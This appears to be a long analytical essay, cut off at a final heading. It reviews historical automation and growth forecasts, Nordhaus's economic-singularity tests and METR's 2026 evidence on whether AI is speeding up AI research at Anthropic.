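In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American writers, academics and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about what it called cybernation, the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee said cybernation would give the economy almost unlimited capacity while needing less and less human labour. Productivity had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, and the committee expected growth to speed up. It also expected no significant creation of private-sector jobs "in coming years" and called for a guaranteed income for everyone.

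Life magazine (1964) reported that the committee had announced an imminent job crisis. That was a fair summary of the memorandum's tone, but the committee gave no date for the end of work and wrote that no responsible observer would try to describe the exact pace of change. It also wanted more cybernation, provided people received an income whether or not they had a job.

The committee's employment forecast failed almost at once. US unemployment, about 5.5% when the committee wrote, fell to 5.0% by August 1964 and 3.8% by February 1966, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014). Private employers added more than 9 million jobs between 1964 and 1969. The committee had extrapolated from the years 1957 to 1962, which included two recessions. A critic in The New York Review of Books argued at the time that unemployment was a serious problem but was not caused by automation.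 Productivity growth also eventually fell short of the committee's expectations. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, then by little more than 1% a year for the rest of the 1970s.

Herbert Simon's *The Shape of Automation* (1965) is harder to classify. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) counts his line that machines would do any work a man can do among the era's warnings of mass unemployment, and dates it to 1956, four years earlier than Muehlhauser does. But Simon's economic forecast was much more moderate. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus quotes him as expecting computers to bring a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". Nordhaus thinks this is hard to reconcile with Simon's technical forecast, because productivity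 would greatly accelerate if computers could do everything people do.

Even Simon's calm forecast was too optimistic about incomes. He thought the average American family would earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century. *Automation Anxiety* (Akst, 2013) recounts his exchange with the economist Robert Heilbroner, who doubted that people could keep finding uses for so much money. Average family income in 2000 was about $66,000, or roughly $12,400 in 1966 dollars, less than half of what Simon expected. Simon also thought workers would receive almost all the gains from higher productivity, but labour's share of US income has fallen since about 1980.

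Congress responded to the automation debate by setting up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM. Its purpose, according to The New York Review of Books, was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". The commission's *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) concluded that technical change had sped up but that a sharp break was unlikely within ten years. It blamed high unemployment on weak demand and said that technology "eliminates jobs, not work".

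The commission proposed an income floor and public jobs for people who could not find work, which can make its report look like an official version of the Triple Revolution memorandum. But it meant these measures for people at a disadvantage in the labour market, in an economy that would still have plenty of jobs. The government projections it published for 1975 can be checked against later official figures:

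| Measure for 1975 | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| People in work | 88.7 million | About 86 million |
| Unemployment rate | 3% (assumed) | 8.5% |
| Wage and salary jobs outside farming | 75.9 million | About 77 million |
| Manufacturing jobs | 19.7 million | About 18.3 million |
| Government jobs | 14.8 million | About 14.7 million |

The shortfall in the first row came from a deep recession. At the assumed 3% unemployment rate, about 91 million people in the actual 1975 labour force would have had jobs. The commission was less successful on productivity. Its chairman wrote that the fast postwar growth in productivity might continue or even accelerate, but it slowed.

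### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk from computerisation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first judged whether 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and used it to score 702 occupations by how much each required dexterity, creativity and social skill. "High risk" meant a score above 0.7.

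News reports often presented Frey and Osborne's 47% figure as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They were not estimating how many employers would actually automate, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. Their method also treats each occupation as a single unit. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the different tasks that people in the same occupation do, and estimated that only 9% of jobs in rich countries were at high risk.

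US unemployment fell from 7.4% in 2013 to a little over 4% in 2025, and payrolls grew by over 20 million people. This refutes the popular version of the forecast, but not a claim about what is technically possible, and the twenty-year period doesn't end until 2033. The ranking of occupations is a better test, and parts of it now look wrong. Frey and Osborne gave writers and application developers scores of about 0.04, among the safest on the list, because the work seemed to need creativity. Writing and programming later became two of the main uses of language models.

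### What would count as explosive growth

Growth economists usually call growth explosive when world output rises by at least 30% a year, the threshold in Open Philanthropy's report on the subject. At that rate the economy doubles in about 2.6 years, compared with about 30 years at 2.3% growth. Nordhaus sets a lower threshold for an economic singularity, 20% a year, at which the economy doubles in 3.8 years.

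Paul Christiano proposed using world output to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever had. In a fast takeoff, annual growth would jump from something like today's 3% to 100% without a complete four-year doubling in between.

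Anyone can check this test against national accounts, but only afterwards. It also assumes that powerful AI will visibly affect the economy before it does anything more drastic. If a company kept its best system for internal research, much of an intelligence explosion could take place inside the company while world output grew at its usual rate.

### Why growth might explode, and what could prevent it

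In an ordinary economy, machines accumulate much faster than workers. Each worker gets more equipment, but each extra machine adds less, and growth settles at a pace set by new technology and population growth. An AI system that could do a worker's job would change this, because a company could copy the system as soon as it had the hardware to run another one. Companies could then use their output to add workers as well as machines.

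Copying alone doesn't produce explosive growth. Suppose that machines do all the work, that capital is worth three years' output and that 5% of it wears out each year. An economy that invests a quarter of its output would grow by about 3.3% a year. Even if it invested everything, it would grow by only 28%. To reach 30% while investing a quarter, each unit of capital would have to produce more than four times as much as before. In the second part of the argument, this improvement comes from AI systems that also do the research, which keeps raising what each machine can produce and so raises the growth rate itself.

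Tasks that resist automation could stop this. Suppose that production has two parts, each half of total cost at the start, and AI makes one part *a* times as productive while the other doesn't change. Output is then multiplied by:

(½a^((σ−1)/σ) + ½)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, the same measure that Whitfill and Wu estimated between computing and research labour. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *a*.

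| Gain on the automated part | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

In the first column, output can never more than double. If house design became free and instant, for example, somebody would still have to lay the bricks, and bricklaying would make up almost all the cost of a house. In the last column, producers can shift towards whatever AI does cheaply, so the unautomated half hardly limits output.

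Automation's effect on growth depends on whether any essential tasks still require people, and for how long. Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft crew. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite. Experience with partial automation may therefore be a poor guide to full automation. However, innovation keeps creating new tasks that people initially do better than machines. Nordhaus accepts that this has happened so far, but points out that a superintelligent machine could learn new tasks faster than they appear.

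### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus wanted signs of an economic singularity that would appear in official statistics before growth became explosive. He built a model in which information capital, such as computers and software, improves by 10% a year, the number of workers stays the same, and σ is 1.25. In the model, growth changes little for decades, then rises as capital takes over a larger share of production, and becomes explosive after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200% a year, even though labour's share of income is shrinking towards zero.

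The machines in this model, unlike Good's, never get faster at improving themselves. Hanson notes in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates although the rate of innovation stays constant. The tests therefore check for a gradual takeover by capital, which could happen without an intelligence explosion.

| Test | What a singularity predicts | Nordhaus's result for the US |
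|---|---|---|
| 1. Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Ambiguous |
| 2. Productivity growth | Rising | Negative |
| 3. Capital's share of national income | Rising | Positive |
| 4. Capital relative to output | Rising at an accelerating rate | Negative |
| 5. Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Positive |
| 6. Productivity growth outside the information-technology industries | Accelerating, if statistics miss improvements in IT | Negative |

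On the first test, published estimates range from about 0.7 to 1.25. Nordhaus got 1.08 from US data for 1948 to 2014, but 0.66 when he allowed for a steady bias in technology towards one input. So the most important number in his model could be above or below the threshold.

Total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital don't explain, grew fastest in the 1950s. From 2000 to 2014 it grew by only 1.0% a year.

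The third test gave some support to the singularity hypothesis. Capital's share of income had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, although housing and measurement problems may explain part of the rise. The fourth test looked at capital per unit of output, which had been falling slowly since 1960. Information capital was growing relative to output but was still too small to reverse the overall decline.

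The rise on the fifth test came from software and other intellectual property, while the share of computers and similar equipment had recently fallen. Nordhaus designed the sixth test for the possibility that statisticians underestimate how quickly computers improve. If they did, airlines and steelmakers would seem to get more output from the same inputs, and their measured productivity would accelerate. He looked at industries from 1987 to 2014 and found no broad acceleration.

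He also asked how long the two positive trends would take to matter. In his model, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. At the recent pace, the US would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same share of all capital. These are straight-line projections of a process that is supposed to accelerate, so they mainly show that the acceleration had not begun. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted the results as evidence against an early singularity but thought that even a singularity a century away would be among the most important facts about the future.

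Nordhaus also tested the demand side, using 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929. If people spent a growing share of their money on goods whose prices were falling fast, the most innovative industries would come to dominate the economy and raise its average growth. Instead, the share spent on these goods tended to shrink, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In his model, this small effect could not produce a singularity in either direction.

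### The tests on newer data

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates part of this exercise every month. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests (productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share) and added other indicators to make twelve. Its ratings on 1 July 2026 were:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
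| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; total factor productivity; labour productivity; capital's share of costs along the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry; energy consumption |
| Contradictory | None |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. That seems right, and even the two strong ratings are weaker than they sound. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend up to 2019 and simulates what would have happened if the trend had stayed flat at its 2010 level. A result in the top 5% of simulations counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15% as mild. An indicator can therefore earn a strong rating just by rising at the same pace as it has since the 1990s. Both strong indicators fit this description, since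 the lab says they are continuing their historical upward trends.

Six of the twelve indicators landed in the top 20%. If they were unrelated, chance alone would put about two or three there, but the indicators overlap, and the method favours long upward trends. Ratings can also change between versions. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab classed interest rates as neutral in an earlier version, called the Takeoff Tracker. Rates should rise if people foresee explosive growth and see less reason to save, but government borrowing and inflation risk can also raise them.

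The lab dropped Nordhaus's fourth test because it doubts his prediction that capital would rise relative to output. The ratio may rise at first as companies accumulate chips and data centres, but it would fall in a fully automated economy, where each unit of capital would have to produce much more than it does today. Nordhaus's negative result on that test is therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than it first appeared.

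### Two forecasts for generative AI

In 2023 Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years and add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for a decade after most firms adopted it. They also said it could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Many reports treated the exposed jobs as lost, as they had with Frey and Osborne's 47%. Briggs and Kodnani expected AI to assist most of these workers, and new jobs to appear for many of the rest.

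Daron Acemoglu reached a much lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the US economy, and assumed that automating 23% of those, or about 4.6% of all tasks, would be profitable within ten years. He used early experiments to estimate average savings of 27% of labour costs, or about 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, his upper estimate for the total productivity gain over the decade.

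A gain of 1.5 percentage points a year adds up to about 16% after ten years, more than twenty times Acemoglu's figure. Briggs and Kodnani forecast output per worker, while Acemoglu forecasts total factor productivity, but this difference explains little of the gap. They disagree mainly about how many tasks AI will take over and whether it will create valuable new ones. Neither forecast is close to explosive growth, since even Briggs and Kodnani's figure would roughly double US productivity growth, to around 3% a year.

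### The evidence by 2026

Investment has grown faster than either forecast required. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, starts from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology firms spent on capital equipment in 2025. They were expected to spend about twice that in 2026, and they risk bankruptcy unless profits rise to match. Wachter and Wachter infer from this spending that a successful AI boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. That estimate reflects what managers are betting on, and investors have overbuilt before, as railway and telecoms companies did.

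AI use is growing more slowly. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites estimates that the usage rate rose from roughly 30% at the end of 2024 to 36% a year later, while only about 13% of working-age adults used AI every day. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, measured with the same Census Bureau question both times.

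Generative AI was involved in 5.7% of all working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. That exceeds the 4.6% of tasks that Acemoglu assumed for the whole decade. If AI cut labour costs in those hours by the 27% he assumed, the gain would be about 0.8%, slightly above his ten-year limit. This doesn't prove him wrong, because using AI for part of an hour is not the same as automating the hour's work. But it suggests that he underestimated how much work AI would reach, and that his forecast now depends more on the savings being small.

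Economists disagree most about productivity. In February 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported Erik Brynjolfsson's view that US productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025 and that the economy was starting to benefit from its earlier investment in AI. Five months later, the Stanford lab he directs, which runs the tracker, found no break from recent levels in labour productivity. Both can be true, because productivity growth varies so much from year to year that one good year is well within its normal range. That also makes 2025 weak evidence for a liftoff.

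In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, CSIS gives a less optimistic explanation of recent productivity growth, which it considers closer to the pattern after the 2008 financial crisis than to the boom of 1995 to 2000. During the boom, output grew by about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%, and productivity rose with it. After the crisis, productivity rose because firms cut labour faster than output. The Stanford ratings are consistent with this on one point, since output is still growing at about its historical average.

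Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers. A gap confined to young workers is consistent with AI replacing routine junior work before more experienced work, but technology firms also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which affected some of the same people. These figures do not show the collapse in private employment that the Triple Revolution committee forecast.

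Software development is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because AI is most widely used there and programmers leave detailed records. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. Developers still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and find users. If writing code and all the other tasks combine as in the σ = 1 case, and nothing else changed, these numbers imply that writing code has a weight of only about a quarter in producing a release. The weight of the other tasks could fall as AI learns to do them, but so far they have kept most of the increase in coding from leading to more releases.

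In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund expected world output to grow by 3.3% that year and US output by 2.4%, and named AI as a source of both faster growth and a possible market correction. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists for longer-range forecasts. Their median forecast for annual US growth was below 5% even in a scenario where AI advanced rapidly. Economists failed to foresee several earlier changes in productivity growth, including the slowdown of the 1970s, so the survey is better evidence of what they believe than of what will happen.

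### Lags and mismeasurement

Advocates of a coming boom have two replies to these modest figures. The first is that official statistics miss the benefits. Someone who gets free medical or legal advice from a chatbot may be better off without adding anything to measured output. The Stanford lab plans to add a measure of such benefits to its tracker.

Nordhaus estimated how large the error could be for information technology in general. Businesses bought 77% of it in 2002, and improvements in what they buy should eventually appear as higher output in other industries. Consumers' purchases came to about 2.5% of the economy. Nordhaus wrote in the 2017 version that if statisticians underestimated improvement in these products by 10% a year, they would underestimate productivity growth by 0.025% a year. By his own numbers, the underestimate would be ten times that, or 0.25 percentage points. That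 error is large enough to matter when choosing between the Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs forecasts. But statisticians would have to miss more than a hundred times as much to measure growth of 2% or 3% a year when the true rate was 30%.

The second reply, that the effects take time, is stronger. Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere but in the productivity statistics, and productivity picked up about eight years later. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend time and money on training staff and reorganising work. Statisticians count these inputs but not most of what they create, so measured productivity dips before it rises. CSIS argues that the recent figures are not a sign of a boom, even when the 2020s are compared with the early years of the personal computer.

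The 1966 commission collected evidence on how long such lags last. One study of 20 major innovations found that the average time from discovery to commercial introduction had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after the Second World War. Another found that it took one to 15 years more for half the firms in an industry to copy an innovation. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so by these standards 2026 is too early to expect its full effect.

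This defence helps Briggs and Kodnani much more than it helps anyone forecasting an economic singularity. A boost of 1.5 percentage points a year could still arrive after firms have taken time to reorganise. For the economy to double every 2.6 years, factories, hospitals and building sites would have to adopt each new generation of AI in a fraction of the time that firms took to adopt a single machine in the 1960s. Adoption is itself one of the tasks that resist automation, unless AI systems can take it over as well.

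## Measurements inside AI companies: is AI speeding up AI research?

If an intelligence explosion began inside an AI company, the company's records should show it long before national accounts did. In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine some of its records. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that its use of AI probably accounted for most of the difference. If so, AI is already speeding up AI research, but nobody has shown that the speed-up can sustain itself. Readers also have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

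### From written code to a self-sustaining loop

AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research, and it can speed up research without setting off an explosion. Four claims therefore need separate evidence:

| Claim | What would support it | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes much of the code | Its share of accepted code | People may spend the time they save on checking the code |
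| Individual researchers get more done | Timed experiments, surveys | Their experiments may have to wait for chips |
| The company's models improve faster | Capability scores over several years | The pace may settle at a new, higher level |
| The speed-up sustains itself | A pace that keeps rising because the models keep improving | This is the condition for an explosion |

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May. It also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI.

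In a short research update published in METR's *Notes* in July, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this eightfold rise means coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual Anthropic researcher gets done. The gain depends on how much of a researcher's output comes from code. If code and all other work combine as in the σ = 1 case for economic output, eight times as much code doubles a researcher's output when code has a weight of one third. With a weight of one quarter, as the figures on software releases implied, output rises by a factor of only 1.7.

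Extra code may also be worth less than the code people would have written anyway. METR found that maintainers of open-source projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

### Timing developers with and without AI

A randomised experiment can show whether AI makes people faster, because the tasks they do with it are chosen at random. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of METR's first such experiment, which Joel Becker and colleagues ran with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

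The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

In August 2025 METR (2026) started a second experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones together did more than 800 tasks.

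| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than these results suggest. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, so the experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

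Timing the work has also become harder, because developers who set an AI agent to work often do something else while they wait, and it is unclear how to divide that time between the two jobs. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much the benefit had grown by early 2026. The experiments do show that people's own estimates of how much faster AI makes them are unreliable.

### What Anthropic's staff report

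Anthropic has asked its staff this question several times. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and were 50% more productive (かわさき, *「仕事の6割でAI活用、生産性50％増」 Anthropicが自社エンジニアのAI利用実態を公開*). About 27% of the work Claude helped with would not otherwise have been done, including many small improvements that had not seemed worth the time. Such work raises output without necessarily bringing the next model closer.

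Later estimates were much higher. Staff put the gain from Claude Mythos Preview at about fourfold. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), by October 2026 people using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The surveys used different methods, so these figures do not form a single series.

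METR considers the October figure very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The figure came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort. A gain for each person is also not the same as a gain for the company.

The size of the exaggeration is hard to guess. The developers in METR's first experiment thought they had worked about 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they had worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce a reported speedup of 12 times only to 8 times, although people may exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive. According to the summary in its *Featured Research*, METR doubts even the much smaller gain of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in its survey.

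AI can make individual researchers much more productive while speeding up the company's overall progress only modestly. In the growth equation for software, if the exponent λ were about 0.28, a twelvefold rise in research effort would only double the pace of progress. λ could be that low if researchers duplicated much of one another's work, or if most of their extra ideas had to wait for computing time.

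Anthropic had earlier used a staff survey to support the opposite conclusion, citing it in a February 2026 risk report as part of the case that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It has therefore discounted staff surveys whether they suggested little automation or a great deal.

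### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the company's R&D pace directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

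Anthropic showed METR its test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and the computing power used for training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring AI's effect on research spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for the project. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information.

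For its main measurement, METR uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. For example, if scores used to rise by 10 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 would mean they now rise by 19.

| Estimate | Pace relative to earlier | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the scores | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 (95% interval) |
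| The same scores under other analysis choices | None given | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | None given |
| Anthropic's figure in the technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | None given |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval allows for random variation in the scores but assumes that METR's method is right. The range across other analysis choices shows how much the result depends on the method. At the low end of that range, 1.1, Anthropic would have made only about 13 months of progress in a year. METR's overall judgement, which combines the scores with everything else it saw, applies to "well-specified tasks", where the goal is clear. METR is less certain about broader work. The project team disagreed, although most members came to believe in a doubling.

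### Why the estimates differ

METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 report because METR included unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. A few points at the end of a series can change its slope considerably, so the finding depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test. The blogger thezvi accepts METR's conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but concedes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. Epoch's public data are also compatible with that view, since they show the best score from any company rising at a steady rate since late 2024.

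Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for why the figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's early scores may be too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The second explanation would make the figure of 1.9 more credible, because competitors' scores would partly reflect preparation for the tests. A simpler possibility is that other companies sped up less than Anthropic did.

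The comparison also depends on the baseline. METR accepts that it may have exaggerated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. Reasoning models are one reason to suspect this, because Epoch AI found that they had improved two to three times as fast as earlier kinds. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, a little over halfway through the baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 that METR uses for its overall judgement.

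Suppose that Anthropic's models improved at one pace for the first 11 months of that baseline, then at twice that pace for the remaining eight months and afterwards. Progress after October 2025 would look 1.4 times as fast as the baseline average, even though the pace had not changed since February. If the later pace were three times the earlier one, progress would look 1.6 times as fast. The switch to reasoning models could therefore explain a good part of the measured acceleration, although probably not all of it if the true figure is 1.9.

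The index consists mostly of tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. But METR notes that the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice, and that some growth rates seem to have risen again recently.

### Training computing and the 80% guess

A company can improve its models just by using more computing power to train them. Anthropic was doing so both before and after October 2025, so computing power could explain why its models began to improve faster only if the amount used for training had also started growing faster. METR had Anthropic's figures for each area of training and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration.

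Other possible causes are that Anthropic hired more researchers, found better data, gave researchers more chips for experiments or had an unusually good idea. METR initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends heavily on computing. Some other input would probably have had to grow a great deal to produce one. AI labour is an obvious candidate, since its use had grown rapidly and staff described large benefits. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

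METR guesses that AI causes most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%, but it did not measure this share. Measuring it would require something like an experiment in which some of Anthropic's research teams worked without AI for months, and no company in a competitive market is likely to agree to that.

If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI causes 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would be 1.2 times the earlier one, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80% share, the speedup from AI would be 1.2 times if the total acceleration is 1.3 times, and 2.1 times if the total is 3 times. METR's best guess is therefore far below the twelvefold gain that staff report.

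METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. For AI to explain 80% of it a year later, AI's contribution must have either grown while the other causes faded, leaving Anthropic's pace about the same, or grown enough to raise the pace further, as it would in a feedback loop. METR's remark about recent growth rates slightly favours a rising pace, but a single year contains too few models to settle the question.

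### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. The findings did depend on removed information, and METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

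Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. But he said that the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could help other companies go faster and so increase the risks METR is worried about.

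That is a plausible reason for hiding research methods, but the team changed its mind after seeing evidence that nobody else can examine. Outside readers can check the reasoning about the index but not most of the reasoning about causes. The estimate is best treated as a well-informed team's judgment, and another team with the same access might have interpreted the evidence differently.

Commercial interests make this harder to judge. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome news of faster progress. But evidence that AI is speeding up its own development also creates pressure for stricter safety measures, and Anthropic's public statement in August estimated a smaller speed-up than METR later did.

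### The August risk report

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR saw, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

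The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but it matters because companies attach safety commitments to thresholds, and a reader told only that the figure is below 2 could as easily imagine 1.2 as 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before serious danger.

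### Measures of how much research AI leads

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", with people supervising. The share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic discloses that it used its own models to rate the work. This is a weakness because a model could share the blind spots of the model whose work it rates.

The index measures work done, and the easiest quarter of the work might contribute much less than a quarter of the progress. This may be why the index seems more dramatic than METR's interviews, in which staff said that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, with few fully autonomous contributions. McCandlish describes METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". However, METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon become more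 important.

An extrapolation of the index quoted by thezvi has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Two measurements six months apart can support many different dates. If the share of research led by Claude kept rising in a straight line, it would reach about 51% in February 2027. If the odds of Claude leading a piece of work kept growing at the same proportional rate, the share would be over 90% by then. Both figures could be much too high if the remaining work is harder to hand over because it involves choosing which questions are worth asking.

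OpenAI measures individual research tasks. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. That month, the writer Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's results on real research tasks and saw no upward trend. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

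These results are consistent with METR's. AI can save a researcher a great deal of time even if the researcher has to step in twice a day, and Anthropic's staff describe that kind of help. But a system that needs regular human intervention cannot run the loop by itself, and one person can use only a limited number of such agents at once.

Public records of discoveries provide a check that doesn't require a company's permission. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined such records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for an effect of language models. These records leave out the training methods that AI companies keep secret. The number of recorded discoveries can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI development, for example when a company applies a new model to hundreds of old mathematical problems. A burst of theorems would show that AI can do research,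 but not that the next model will arrive sooner.

### Has anyone observed the loop?

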